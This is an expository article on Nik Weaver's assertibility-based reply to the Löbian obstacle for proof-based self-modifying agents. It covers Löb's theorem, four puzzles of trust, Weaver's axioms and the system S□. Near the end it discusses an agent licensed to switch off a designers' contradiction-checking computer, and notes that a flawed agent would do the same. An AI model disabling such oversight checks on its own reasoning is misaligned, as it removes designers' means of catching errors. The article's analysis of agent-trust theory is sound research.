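# Nik Weaver's reply to the Löbian obstacle: assertibility and agents that trust their own reasoning

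## Löb's theorem and four puzzles for an agent that acts only on proof

The Löbian obstacle, named after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is a difficulty for artificial agents that act only on what they can prove. Such an agent may establish that a second reasoner uses exactly the same axioms and rules as it does, and that this reasoner has proved some statement, yet still be unable to conclude that the statement is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in a 2013 paper on AI systems that rewrite themselves or build their own successors. Their work grew out of workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The mathematician Nik Weaver replied in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), proposing that the agent reason about which statements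 are assertible, a weaker notion than truth, and act on statements it finds assertible.

### Proof, soundness and Löb's theorem

A formal system consists of a precise language, axioms and rules of inference. A proof in the system is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, so a computer can check it. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, is the usual example. Below, S is the system in which an agent reasons. S is at least as strong as PA, and a computer can list the axioms of S.

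Sentences and proofs are finite strings, so one can code each of them as a number. The claim that a sentence A has a proof in S then becomes an ordinary claim about numbers, written Prov(A), and S can prove or fail to prove it like any other. One direction gives no trouble. If S proves A, then S also proves Prov(A), because checking a finished proof is a finite computation and S is strong enough to reproduce it. The opposite direction is soundness, the property that whatever S proves is true. The language of S has no way to state this in one sentence, since it has no word for "true". What it can express is a scheme, with one sentence for every A:

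Prov(A) → A

The arrow means "if … then". An agent that could prove every instance of this soundness scheme could always infer A from "there is a proof of A".

Consistency is a special case of the soundness scheme. When A is 0=1, the scheme gives "if 0=1 is provable, then 0=1". Since S proves that 0 is not 1, this is equivalent to "0=1 is not provable". That sentence expresses the consistency of S, written Con(S), because an inconsistent system proves everything, including 0=1. Any other sentence that S refutes also gives an instance equivalent to Con(S). Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that S, if it is consistent, does not prove Con(S). So a consistent S cannot prove the soundness scheme for any sentence it refutes.

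Löb showed that S also cannot prove the scheme for sentences whose truth is still unsettled. If S proves Prov(A) → A, then S proves A. S therefore proves an instance of the scheme only when A is a theorem anyway, which makes the instance useless.

The theorem follows from Gödel's in a few steps. Suppose that S proves Prov(A) → A but does not prove A. Then S remains consistent when "not A" is added as an axiom, since otherwise S would prove A. The enlarged system proves both "not A" and Prov(A) → A, so it proves that A is not provable in S. That statement is equivalent to the enlarged system's consistency, so the system proves itself consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

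Adding the soundness scheme for S as new axioms does not help. The stronger system has its own soundness scheme, and Löb's theorem applies to that system too.

### The agent M and its spaceship

Weaver calls this "an unhappy but familiar phenomenon" for a human logician, but it is a more serious problem for a machine that may act only on proof. He imagines a machine M that reasons in S and may perform a certain action once it has proved a certain sentence, the licence for that action. In MIRI's *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, an interview from February 2014, Weaver gives an example in which the action is to build a spaceship and the licence A is the sentence "the ship will not blow up".

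In his announcement of the first draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky argues for requiring proof because an agent may modify itself many times, and if each rewriting carries a small, independent chance of catastrophe, the chances add up. A proof from true axioms carries no such chance, however many steps follow. He concedes that the formalism is very far from how a realistic AI would work, but compares it to studying perfect chess with unlimited computing power, where anyone who cannot solve even that version is confused about the game.

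Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had a larger decision in mind, whether an agent should build a successor. Suppose M considers building one that reasons in S and acts only after proving that its action serves M's goal. M can read the successor's code and prove that every action it takes will come with a proof, in S, that the action serves the goal. To approve the successor, M must prove that the actions will in fact serve the goal. That further step requires the soundness scheme for whatever sentences the successor may prove, and by Löb's theorem M cannot prove that scheme. M could approve a successor with a weaker system whose soundness S does prove, but then each generation would reason less powerfully than the last. This is the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer two constructions against it, which they describe as only partial solutions. The obstacle depends on the demand for proof.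 Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that agents who reason probabilistically escape it, though Armstrong gave no positive result for them.

Part of the framing originally came from Weaver. *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* (2005) attacked a received view about predicativism, a philosophy of mathematics on which sets must be "built up from below". The logicians Solomon Feferman and Kurt Schütte had each argued that predicative reasoning can reach every ordinal below a certain infinite ordinal, Γ₀, and no further. Weaver raised a general difficulty for any such limit. If we can show that a rational actor would accept every statement in some set, then the actor ought to see this too and go beyond the set, for instance by asserting that it is consistent. So the set does not contain everything the actor would accept.

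Weaver listed several ways in which a defender might resist. The actor might be a finitist who does not recognise an infinite set as legitimate, or the language might be unable to express consistency. Or perhaps the actor can see that an acceptable proof exists for each statement and yet cannot go on to accept them all. Of this last option Weaver remarked that "it is difficult to imagine a plausible set of beliefs" that would block the step. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff quote the passage, trimmed of the list around it, because an agent confined to a formal system seems to be stuck in just that position. (The 2005 paper was itself controversial. Feferman wrote a detailed critique and Weaver a full response, as Weaver (2005), in *Solomon Feferman's response to "Predicativity beyond Gamma_0"*, told a mailing list of logicians.)

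Weaver told MIRI that the reply began as an immediate reaction to MIRI's paper, because the theory of assertibility Weaver had developed over some years of work on truth and circularity ought to be relevant. According to MIRI, Weaver gave a tutorial on the reply on the first day of its December 2013 workshop. The reply, dated 20 December, thanks the workshop's participants and acknowledges a grant from the US National Science Foundation.

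### Trusting an assistant, and trusting oneself

Weaver's paper opens with four puzzles, most of them adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Weaver calls them paradoxes in the sense that they are highly counterintuitive, though none is a contradiction.

The puzzle of naturalistic trust arises when M delegates the proving. M has an idea for a proof that the ship will not blow up, but the details are extremely tedious, so M writes a program to fill them in and check them. The program reports success. M has already proved that the program works correctly and that it reasons in S, so M can now prove Prov(A). But M must prove A itself before it can act, and without the soundness scheme it cannot infer A from Prov(A). No report from the program would help unless it included the proof. M therefore has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though the result of the check is already certain.

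The same problem can arise with a single reasoner. M might find a short proof that a proof of A exists, and even an algorithm that provably writes it out, but the proof itself might be too long to compute in practice. M can then prove that it could prove A, but it still doesn't build the ship because it can't feasibly produce the proof. Weaver calls this the puzzle of reflective trust.

Both have an easy remedy. M's programmer can add a rule that Prov(A) licenses whatever A licenses. The rule does not conflict with Löb's theorem, since M acts on Prov(A) without inferring A. Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the workshop, works through a case in *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013). M comes across a theorem prover that displays a lemma B, and M can prove that B implies A. Then M can prove that this implication is provable, and, having verified how the prover works, M can prove that B is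 provable. Together these give Prov(A), so M may build. If the prover has only shown that B is provable, M gets Prov(Prov(A)). The programmer can let that count as a licence too, and likewise for further levels of provability.

Fallenstein and Yudkowsky were both sceptical when they heard this. The remedy fails if the prover applies M's own relaxed standard and displays B whenever it has found a proof of B, a proof that B is provable, or a proof at any higher level. M can then establish only that B is provable at *some* level. No particular sentence in the series follows from that, so M may not act. The remedy works if the prover displays B only when it has proved B itself, or if it displays the number of levels next to B.

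Fallenstein then argued that the refusal may be correct. In the post's example, a mathematician accepts a theorem because her thesis advisor vouches for it. The advisor accepted it from an earlier advisor, and so on back through an infinite past. Everyone in the chain has checked that the previous person reasons impeccably, but nobody has ever proved the theorem. Numbered levels rule this out. A prover that relies on another prover's report at level 1584 must report at level 1585 or above, so the levels fall with each step back, and after finitely many steps the chain must reach someone who proved the theorem.

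Dropping the count can be disastrous. We could define an action as acceptable if it is safe or if S proves that it is acceptable, and let M perform acceptable actions. Gödel's techniques allow this self-reference. But from the definition alone, S proves "if it is provable that the action is acceptable, then the action is acceptable". By Löb's theorem, S then proves that the action is acceptable. This argument doesn't depend on whether the ship is safe, so M would be free to build one that is certain to explode.

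### Every instance, but not the general statement

In the puzzle of reflectively coherent trust the licence is a general statement, "for every n, A(n)". Let A(n) be "the ship does not blow up on day n". M may be able to prove A(0), A(1), A(2) and each further instance, and yet not the general statement. By itself this is no cause for alarm. Weaver's example is the claim that the first n digits of π contain no run of 100 consecutive 9s. A finite computation might confirm it for each n without there being any uniform reason why it holds for all of them. The puzzle begins when M also proves

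for every n, Prov(A(n))

so that M has a proof that no instance will ever fail to have a proof. M still cannot infer that A(n) holds for every n. The rule that Prov(A) licenses what A licenses does not help, because it would require a proof that the *general* statement is provable, and M has only a proof that each instance is. Nor is M short of time, as it was with the astronomically long proof. There may be no proof of the general statement to find.

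Could one design S so that this never happens? Call S reflectively coherent if, whenever it proves "for every n, Prov(A(n))", it also proves "for every n, A(n)". Weaver shows that no consistent S has this property. The argument, which as Weaver notes appears already in a 1962 paper by Feferman, takes a well-chosen A. Let A(g) be the sentence "g is not the code of a proof of 0=1 in S". Now reason inside S about an arbitrary number g:

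- If g is not the code of such a proof, a finite computation confirms this, and so S proves A(g).
- If g is the code of such a proof, S is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, and so S proves A(g).

Either way, A(g) is provable. This reasoning can take place in S, so S proves "for every g, Prov(A(g))". If S were reflectively coherent, it would also prove "for every g, A(g)". But that sentence is Con(S), the statement that no number codes a proof of 0=1, and a consistent S does not prove Con(S), by Gödel's second theorem.

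Yudkowsky and Herreshoff nevertheless state in their draft of 7 October 2013 that one of their constructions is reflectively coherent. Weaver's paper does not discuss this claim. It presents the matter as a question they ask, and answers no. If the term means the same thing in both papers, the claim and Weaver's answer cannot both be correct. The proof just given is short and covers every consistent system with listable axioms and enough arithmetic. The post announcing the first draft had warned that nobody had reviewed the draft and that it might contain mathematical errors.

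A consistent system can have a related property. If its axioms include the soundness of a second system, in a form that covers formulas with a variable, then whenever it proves that the second system proves every instance A(n), it also proves the general statement. Logicians had used this relation for decades. In the hierarchies that Weaver criticised in 2005, each system proves a general statement once it has proved that an earlier system proves all the instances. The statement in the October draft could be right if read as a claim about two different systems, but it would not then give M confidence in M's own system, which the puzzle requires.

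The result also casts doubt on Weaver's parenthetical remark in 2005 that it is hard to imagine a reasoner who can see that every instance is provable but cannot accept them all. Every consistent formal system of the kind M uses is such a reasoner. In 2013 Weaver concludes only that, although M cannot make the inference, it still seems reasonable that a proof of "for every n, Prov(A(n))" should permit the same actions as a proof of "for every n, A(n)".

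### A or provably A

The remaining puzzle, disjunctive trust, is due in this form to Cameron Freer. Take any sentence R that nobody has settled. Suppose M can prove that if R is true, the ship will not blow up, and that if R is false, there is a proof that the ship will not blow up. Weaver's example for R in the 2014 interview was the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem at the time, but any unsettled sentence will do. Since R is either true or false, M has a proof of

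A or Prov(A)

Under the relaxed rule, a proof of either half of this disjunction would license the ship, but M has proved neither, because both depend on R. M also can't replace A with Prov(A) inside the disjunction. That would require a proof in S that A implies Prov(A), which S does not in general provide, even though a finished proof of A yields a proof of Prov(A). Letting M act on a proof of Prov(Prov(A)), or of any further iteration, doesn't help.

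A cruder rule would ignore provability altogether. Let M take any sentence it has proved, strike out the provability predicates, and treat what is left as a licence. "A or Prov(A)" becomes "A or A", and "for every n, Prov(A(n))" becomes "for every n, A(n)", so both of the stubborn puzzles would disappear. Unfortunately the operation can turn a theorem into a falsehood. PA proves a version of Gödel's second theorem about itself:

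Prov(Con(PA)) → Prov(0=1)

PA proves that if it proves its own consistency, Con(PA), then it proves 0=1. Deleting the two outer provability predicates from this theorem leaves Con(PA) → 0=1, which means that PA is inconsistent. Con(PA) also contains a provability predicate, and deleting that one too leaves "if 0 is not 1, then 0=1", which is false. An agent that dropped provability predicates in this way would act on falsehoods derived from true theorems.

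The more natural idea is to add a truth predicate to S, with axioms that imply that every theorem of S is true. M could then infer A from "A or Prov(A)", because if A is a theorem, it is true, and so A holds. This works for proofs in the original S, but M and any assistant it builds will now reason in the enlarged system. If the truth predicate applies to all sentences that contain it, the liar paradox makes the system inconsistent. If it applies only to sentences of the original S, M may prove that A is provable in the enlarged system and still be unable to infer A, because the proof of A may use the truth predicate. Partial truth predicates like those Saul Kripke devised, which apply to some of the sentences containing them, don't solve the problem either. Löb's theorem applies to any extension of S, so no consistent extension can prove, for every sentence A, that A holds if it is provable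 in that extension.

That rules out every repair that would let M infer more. The relaxed rule for Prov(A) changed only what M may act on, but it failed because provability obeys too few laws for M to handle a disjunction or a general statement. Weaver keeps this strategy but replaces the provability predicate with "is assertible".

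## What "assertible" means and which laws it obeys

Weaver calls a sentence assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. For a mathematical sentence, the justification is a proof, though not one in S or any other particular formal system. *The semantic conception of proof* (Weaver 2011), which supplies the axioms for the 2013 reply, describes such a proof as a piece of language that compels a rational reader to accept its conclusion. This report calls this a compelling proof, to distinguish it from a formal one.

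Weaver (2010), in *Intuitionism and the liar paradox*, argues that no formal system contains all and only the compelling proofs. He uses the example of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If we know that these axioms are valid, we also know that ZFC is consistent, so we have a compelling proof of its consistency, which ZFC itself does not prove, by Gödel's second theorem. If we do not know that the axioms are valid, some formal proofs in ZFC may not be compelling. The same dilemma arises for any other system.

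Assertibility also differs from truth. "There are infinitely many primes" is a statement about numbers, but saying that it is assertible is a statement about proofs. Weaver complains that constructive mathematicians, who explain a statement's meaning by what would prove it, often conflate the two.

### Logic without "A or not A"

The laws for □ use intuitionistic logic, which explains "or", "not" and "if" by what would count as a proof. A proof of "A or B" is a proof of A or a proof of B. A proof of A → B is an argument that compels us to accept B once we grant A. "Not A" is short for A → 0=1. We therefore can't assume "A or not A", because we may have neither a proof nor a refutation of A. We also can't infer A from "not not A", because showing that "not A" leads to 0=1 doesn't give us a proof of A.

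Weaver keeps "A or not A" as an axiom for ordinary arithmetical sentences. He withholds it only from sentences that contain □, because the validity of one argument can depend on the validity of another, or on its own. Weaver (2011) gives an example in *Truth and the liar paradox*. Let A assert that a certain text p does not prove A, and let p read "Inspection shows that this text does not prove A". If p proves A, then a falsehood has a proof, so p presumably does not prove A. But if inspection always reveals such failures, then p is a correct argument for A and therefore proves it.

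Weaver assumes that we can in principle recognise any genuine proof as a proof, but he thinks inspection cannot always settle whether p proves A. Similarly, running a program that halts will show that it halts, but no general method can show, for every program that runs forever, that it never halts.

### Five axioms and capture

The symbol □ applies to the code number of a sentence, and that sentence may itself contain □. Weaver adopts five axioms and one scheme, capture, which has an instance for every sentence. The double arrow means that each side implies the other.

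| Law | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Or | □(A or B) ↔ (□A or □B) | "A or B" is assertible if and only if A is assertible or B is. |
| And | □(A and B) ↔ (□A and □B) | "A and B" is assertible if and only if both are. |
| There exists | (for some n, □A(n)) → □(for some n, A(n)) | If some instance is assertible, so is the claim that there is one. |
| For all | □(for every n, A(n)) ↔ (for every n, □A(n)) | A general statement is assertible if and only if every instance is. |
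| Implication | □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | If A → B and A are both assertible, so is B. |
| Capture | A → □A | If A, then A is assertible. |

Two of the five axioms, those for implication and "there exists", hold in one direction only. A method for turning any proof of A into a proof of B would show that B is provable if A is, but that is not a proof of A → B. If we have a compelling proof that p proves "for some n, A(n)", we can extract a particular n from p only by assuming that p is sound.

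As the argument about reflective coherence showed, formal provability does not obey the "for all" axiom. A consistent S proves of each number that it does not code a proof of 0=1, but S does not prove the general statement, Con(S). Assertibility can obey the axiom only because Weaver allows very long proofs. In 2011 Weaver argued that separate proofs of the instances need not combine into a single proof of them all, unless a proof may be as large as the range of n. For the natural numbers, this means combining infinitely many proofs into one.

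A finite recipe for producing a proof of each instance would not be enough to prove the general statement. The 2011 paper describes a program that takes positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, works out aⁿ + bⁿ and cⁿ, and checks digit by digit that they differ. Since Fermat's Last Theorem is true, the program yields a proof of every instance, but nobody would accept it as a proof of the theorem. The perfect justifications in the "for all" axiom therefore belong to an idealised reasoner who can grasp an infinite proof, which M could never write down.

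### Why capture and not release

Under the intuitionistic reading, capture requires a way of turning any proof of A into a proof that A is assertible. Weaver does this by exhibiting the proof of A itself, since a proof can compel someone to accept A only if they can recognise that it proves A.

Release is the converse law, □A → A. A proof q of □A identifies some p and shows that p proves A. Discarding q and keeping p gives us a proof of A only if q's conclusion about p is true. As Weaver argues, any such justification of release is circular, because it assumes that compelling proofs are reliable in general, including proofs that use release.

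This charge needs some care, because in a loose sense every rule of logic applies to proofs that may already have used it. In his 2010 paper, Weaver tests a principle by asking whether its justification would still work if the principle were wrong and people used it in their proofs anyway. The justification for release fails this test, because a faulty q might pick out a p that does not prove A. The justification for capture passes, because it relies on our ability to recognise proofs, not on the truth of their conclusions.

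Weaver objects to making proofs reliable by definition, where nothing counts as a proof of A unless A is true. He argues that this definition would need a notion of truth for sentences about proof, and that those sentences have no settled meaning until we have said what a proof is.

Weaver compares release to an axiom that affirms the consistency of a system containing that axiom. Anyone who accepts PA can safely add Con(PA). But Gödel's techniques also produce a sentence C asserting that PA together with C is consistent. Adding C to PA gives a system that proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem.

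We can still infer A once we have proved □A. This is release as a rule, and it relies only on that proof. The implication □A → A is much stronger because it also applies when □A is only supposed, and because it lets us infer "A is not assertible" from "not A". Weaver's 2011 systems include the rule, but the 2013 system omits it because including it would complicate the statement of that paper's main theorem.

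### A sentence that denies its own assertibility

The argument for release fails because it is circular, but release itself is also untenable. To see why, let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible", which Gödel's techniques again provide. Weaver reasons about L roughly as follows.

1. Suppose L.
2. Then not-□L, by the definition of L.
3. Also □L, by capture.
4. Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other, so not-L.
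5. Then □(not-L), by capture again.
6. Also not-not-□L, because L is equivalent to not-□L and line 4 refutes L.

So L is refutable, and its refutation is assertible. This looks close to a contradiction, since L denies that L is assertible and we have just refuted L. But line 6 does not give us □L, because intuitionistic logic does not cancel a double negation. Nor can we get from not-L to not-□L. The most we can add comes from the implication axiom. Since not-L is short for L → 0=1, line 5 gives

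7. □L → □(0=1).

If we add release, its instance □L → L, together with not-L, gives not-□L, which contradicts line 6. Dropping the capture scheme, which lines 3 and 5 both use, would not avoid the problem, because Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, derives a contradiction without it. By release, □L implies L, and L implies not-□L. So □L implies its own negation, which proves not-□L, and that is equivalent to L. We have now proved L, and a sentence we have proved is surely assertible, so □L also holds, which contradicts not-□L.

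Excluded middle causes a different problem, because it makes 0=1 assertible. Suppose we had "□L or not-□L". If □L, then line 7 gives □(0=1). If not-□L, we contradict line 6, and □(0=1) follows because everything follows from a contradiction. The system might still be formally consistent, because an interpretation on which every sentence is assertible satisfies all the laws in the table. But □ would no longer distinguish justified sentences from unjustified ones, and the release rule would let us infer 0=1 from □(0=1).

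### "0=1 is not not assertible"

Even without release or excluded middle, the laws have an odd consequence. Suppose that 0=1 is not assertible. By line 7, L is not assertible either, since □L would give □(0=1). But line 6 refutes not-□L. So the supposition leads to a contradiction, and we have proved

not-not-□(0=1)

The proof needs only L, capture and the implication axiom, so it works in the system of the 2013 reply, although it does not appear in that paper. Weaver had already proved a version of the result for an earlier system in *Constructive truth and circularity* (2009).

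In October 2025 Weaver wrote that one could paraphrase the theorem as "we cannot rule out the possibility" that 0=1 is assertible. This understates the theorem. We also cannot yet rule out either answer to an open question, but assuming one of them need not lead to a contradiction, whereas assuming that 0=1 is unassertible does. Weaver was more accurate in 2009, commenting that we could convert any proof that we reason consistently into a proof of 0=1. On this view, we can hope to be consistent only if we avoid principles that would let us prove that we are.

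Weaver also compares the theorem to PA's own version of Gödel's result, that if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0=1. The comparison is imperfect because the statement about PA assumes a formal proof of consistency, whereas the theorem about □ assumes only that 0=1 is not assertible. The theorem's closest counterpart for PA would be Con(PA) → 0=1, which is false. The two results are analogous only if the arrow is read intuitionistically, so that assuming something amounts to being given a proof of it. If a reader takes "not" in its everyday sense, the theorem contradicts the belief that 0=1 has no compelling proof.

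Weaver (2025), in *Truth and meaningfulness*, replies that a compelling proof of 0=1 would be "outrageous", but that nothing outside our reasoning guarantees that the axioms we keep adopting will stay consistent. This is a good reason not to assert that 0=1 is unassertible, but it doesn't justify asserting the opposite. The theorem depends on capture for that step.

### Is the notion too vague, and does capture prove too much?

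Weaver anticipates the objection that assertibility is meaningless or too vague for exact analysis, and answers mainly by presenting the axioms. In the 2010 paper, he replies more philosophically that if formal proof were the only kind, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes would be correct only in the sense that it follows the rules of some system, and mathematics would be a game with symbols. He also argues that a notion of proof that no formal system fully captures should trouble us no more than the notion of a set, which no list of axioms fully captures either.

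Stating axioms for □ shows that we can reason precisely about it, but it does not show that the axioms describe rational justification, since they also hold if everything is assertible. M can use the axioms without determining what they describe, but its designers need to determine this if they want M's actions to be justified.

Andre Kornell, who had discussed these ideas with Weaver, accepts much of the approach but not this absolute notion. In *On sequents of Σ formulas* (2017), Kornell reports having no intuition of a complete and objective notion of conclusive demonstration. Kornell instead defines a sentence as assertible *from a given theory* if it has an intuitionistic derivation, possibly infinite, from the theory's axioms and true sentences that some procedure could verify. Capture then holds for the verifiable sentences but not for every sentence.

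That restriction is relevant to a second objection, that capture makes every truth justifiable. We ordinarily think a statement might be true even if no argument could ever establish it. In 2025 Weaver linked capture to what the philosopher Michael Dummett called principle K, that if a statement is true, it must be possible in principle to know this. Weaver says only that capture "might be defensible" on Dummett's grounds. He also offers a constructivist defence, on which mathematical reality becomes definite as we adopt stronger axioms, so a statement cannot be true before we have axioms that prove it.

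For any arithmetical sentence A, the 2013 system has "A or not A" as an axiom. Applying capture to each half gives "□A or □(not-A)". So for every arithmetical sentence, even one that S can neither prove nor refute, the system proves that either the sentence or its negation has a perfect justification. This is reasonable if a justification may involve checking infinitely many cases, as the "for all" axiom already requires, and Weaver accepts completed infinities. But "assertible" then covers far more than any person or machine could justify, and principle K holds only if we read "in principle" very generously.

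### From constructive truth to assertibility

In 2009 Weaver called the notion constructive truth and formalised it without quantifiers. That version did not assume that everything follows from a falsehood, so its logic was even weaker than intuitionistic logic. The usual argument for this principle is that 0=1 has no proof, so any proof of it can trivially be turned into a proof of anything else. Weaver objected that this argument, like release, presupposes that all proofs are reliable.

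The 2009 system had only the right-to-left half of the "or" axiom. The 2011 papers added the other half, along with quantifiers and the release rule. *Reasoning about constructive concepts* (Weaver 2011) applied similar laws to Russell's paradox. Let R be the concept that applies to exactly those concepts that provably do not fall under themselves. If R falls under itself, then 0=1 is provable. The claim that R does not fall under itself is refutable. As with L, no contradiction results. The paper's system also restored the principle that everything follows from a falsehood. The December 2013 reply added the assertibility predicate to arithmetic and dropped the release rule.

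Weaver's book *Truth And Assertibility* (2015) uses an assertibility predicate to repair Gottlob Frege's inconsistent system of logic and Alfred Tarski's definition of truth. According to Weaver, the book also shows that Peano arithmetic with such a predicate can prove that all its own theorems are assertible.

The two 2025 papers add predicates for "is true" and "is meaningful". Truth obeys the law that A is true if and only if A, provided A is meaningful, and capture also requires A to be meaningful. Neither paper lists the left-to-right half of the "or" axiom. The larger change is to the release rule, which Weaver accepted without restriction in 2011 on the grounds that anyone who has proved □A ought to accept A. By October 2025 Weaver held that the rule, taken as a global principle, could be accused of the same circularity as the corresponding implication, and used it in the new system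 only for what the paper calls "cosmetic purposes".

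## A system that affirms its own soundness, and what that permits

To act on assertibility, M must reason in a system that contains □. Weaver builds such a system, S□, from any S whose language is that of arithmetic. S□ has four groups of main axioms:

- the axioms of S
- the axioms of intuitionistic logic, for every sentence of the larger language
- the principle of induction, also for the larger language
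- the five axioms for □ and every instance of capture

Weaver then adds one more, the jump axiom:

for every g, if g is the code number of a main axiom, then □(g)

Capture already gives □A for any single axiom A, since S□ contains both A and A → □A. But S□ has infinitely many axioms, and a proof can apply capture to only finitely many of them. The jump axiom covers the assertibility of all the main axioms in one statement. It is not a main axiom, so it does not cover its own assertibility.

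### Every theorem is assertible

From here on, Prov(A) means that A has a proof in S□. Weaver's first theorem is that S□ proves

for every sentence A, Prov(A) → □A

This is assertible soundness. It is a single sentence because □ applies to code numbers and "for every" can range over them, whereas the soundness scheme needs a separate sentence for each A. The argument takes place inside S□ and goes through an arbitrary formal proof line by line.

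1. Every main axiom is assertible, by the jump axiom.
2. The jump axiom, J, is assertible too. S□ has J as an axiom and J → □J as an instance of capture, so it proves □J.
3. The only rule of inference is modus ponens, which infers B from A and A → B. If A and A → B are both assertible, then so is B, by the implication axiom.
4. By induction on the number of lines, every line of every proof is assertible, including the last.

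Weaver's version of modus ponens also works under a "for every n". The "for all" axiom splits the general statements into their instances, step 3 applies to each instance, and the same axiom recombines the results.

Step 4 applies induction to a statement that contains □, which is why S□ needs induction for the larger language. Kornell, by contrast, studies theories in a logic without general negation or implication. These theories have a truth predicate and can prove that each of their own inferences preserves truth, but they cannot use induction to combine the steps. For each n, they prove that no proof of n lines ends in a falsehood, but they do not prove the general statement for all n, which is their consistency. S□ can use induction, but the result it proves is about assertibility rather than truth.

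S□ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. The argument about reflective coherence applies to S□ as it does to S, so S□ proves, for every g, that "g is not the code of a proof of 0=1" is provable. Assertible soundness turns "provable" into "assertible", and the "for all" axiom then gives

□Con(S□)

None of this conflicts with Löb's theorem, which concerns Prov(A) → A. Assertible soundness gives only Prov(A) → □A, and getting from □A to A would require release, the principle □A → A. Löb's theorem gives a further reason to reject release. If Weaver had included it among the main axioms, the same proof would yield Prov(A) → □A, and then Prov(A) → A, for every A. By Löb's theorem, every sentence would then be a theorem.

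The release rule, which infers A from a finished proof of □A, would do less damage, but it would complicate the result. Suppose a proof contains the line □A and then uses the rule to infer A. The argument above shows that the first line is assertible, which gives □□A but not □A. Each use of the rule adds one more box, so a proof of A that uses the rule k times shows only that A with k+1 boxes holds. Weaver does not object to the rule here. Someone who accepts S□ can go on to accept proofs that use the rule once, then twice, and so on.

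### What S□ cannot prove

An agent that acts on □A needs some assurance that S□ does not prove □A for a false A. Mere consistency is easy to show. If every sentence counts as assertible, the axioms for □ and the jump axiom all hold, so S□ is consistent if S is. But □(0=1) is also true on this interpretation, so this argument does not rule out that S□ proves □(0=1).

Weaver's second theorem closes this gap, and it is the safety theorem for an agent that uses □. If S is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, then S□ does not prove A, □A, □□A, or A with any other fixed number of boxes in front.

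The proof sorts sentences into growing sets F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, which Weaver describes as sentences "that we determine to be false". Once a sentence enters, it stays in all later sets. The rules of entry are these:

- A false equation such as 0=1 enters at stage 0.
- □A enters one stage after A does, so no sentence of this form enters at stage 0.
- "A and B" enters when either part has entered, and "A or B" when both have.
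- A "for every n" statement enters when one instance has entered, and a "for some n" statement when all of them have.
- A → B enters at the first stage where B is in the set and A is not.

Every false arithmetical sentence A enters at stage 0, so □A enters at stage 1, □□A at stage 2, and so on. Weaver then checks that no axiom of S□ ever enters, which requires S to be sound because a false axiom would enter at stage 0. Modus ponens cannot produce a sentence in the sets from premises that never enter. If A → B never enters, then A is in the set at every stage where B is, so if A never enters either, neither does B. Therefore no theorem of S□ belongs to any of the sets.

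Weaver's paper does not work through an example, but the rules settle the awkward case of 0=1:

| Sentence | When it enters |
|---|---|
| 0=1 | stage 0 |
| not-□(0=1) | stage 0 |
| □(0=1) | stage 1 |
| □(0=1) or not-□(0=1) | stage 1 |
| not-not-□(0=1) | never |

"Not-□(0=1)" is short for □(0=1) → 0=1. It enters the set of rejected sentences at stage 0 because 0=1 is already in the set and □(0=1) is not. Both "0=1 is assertible" and "0=1 is not assertible" end up in the set, and so does the instance of excluded middle that joins them. The double negation of that instance, which S□ proves, is never rejected.

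This construction does not single out Weaver's axioms as correct. In 2011 Weaver observed that a similar proof would work with a stronger law, which says that A → B is assertible if the assertibility of A implies the assertibility of B. Weaver left that law out because its justification was unclear, though adding it would be consistent.

The theorem assumes that S is sound, and consistency would not be enough. Let S be PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". S is consistent if PA is, by Gödel's second theorem. But S□ proves that PA proves 0=1. Since S□ contains PA, it also proves Prov(0=1), and assertible soundness then gives □(0=1). S□ can then prove □A for every A, because 0=1 → A is an assertible law of logic. S□ remains consistent, since it never proves 0=1 itself, but an agent that acted on □A could do anything.

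### The box rule and the four puzzles

Weaver resolves the puzzles by requiring M to reason in S□ or a similar system and having its programmer add the box rule, under which □A licenses any action that A licenses. The rule applies to □A in turn, so □□A also licenses the action, as does A preceded by any fixed number of boxes. The safety theorem covers exactly these sentences.

The puzzles about trusting an assistant and trusting one's own unfinished proof now have the same solution. In both, M knows Prov(A), infers □A by assertible soundness, and may act. The relaxed rule about Prov(A) had already solved these two puzzles, but not the other two.

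When M has proved that every instance A(n) is provable, it can reason

(for every n, Prov(A(n))) → (for every n, □A(n)) → □(for every n, A(n))

The first step uses assertible soundness and the second uses the "for all" axiom. For the disjunction, M reasons

(A or Prov(A)) → (A or □A) → (□A or □A) → □A

Here the middle step replaces A with □A, which capture allows. Formal provability has no such law.

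Suppose M's designers run a second computer that searches M's theorems for a contradiction, and M may switch it off once M has proved Con(S□). If S□ is consistent, M will never prove Con(S□). But M does prove □Con(S□), so under the box rule it may switch the computer off. If S is sound, this is the right decision, because by the safety theorem the search would never find anything. However, the same short derivation of □Con(S□) works for every S, so an agent with inconsistent axioms would also derive it and would switch off a computer that was about to find the contradiction. M's permission is therefore not evidence that S□ is consistent, and that evidence has to come from the designers' reasons for trusting S.

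Weaver asks whether the box rule permits too much, and returns to the theorem that defeated the crude rule of deleting provability predicates: if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0=1. M cannot treat this theorem as a licence for whatever Con(PA) → 0=1 licenses, because assertible soundness lets it infer "assertible" from "provable" but not the reverse. M can weaken the theorem's conclusion to □(0=1), but it cannot replace the hypothesis, "PA proves Con(PA)", with the weaker □Con(PA). The axioms also give no way to get from □Con(PA) → □(0=1) to □(Con(PA) → 0=1). The safety theorem gives a more general answer. Con(PA) → 0=1 is a false sentence of arithmetic, so if S is sound, it does not become a theorem however many boxes are put in front of it.

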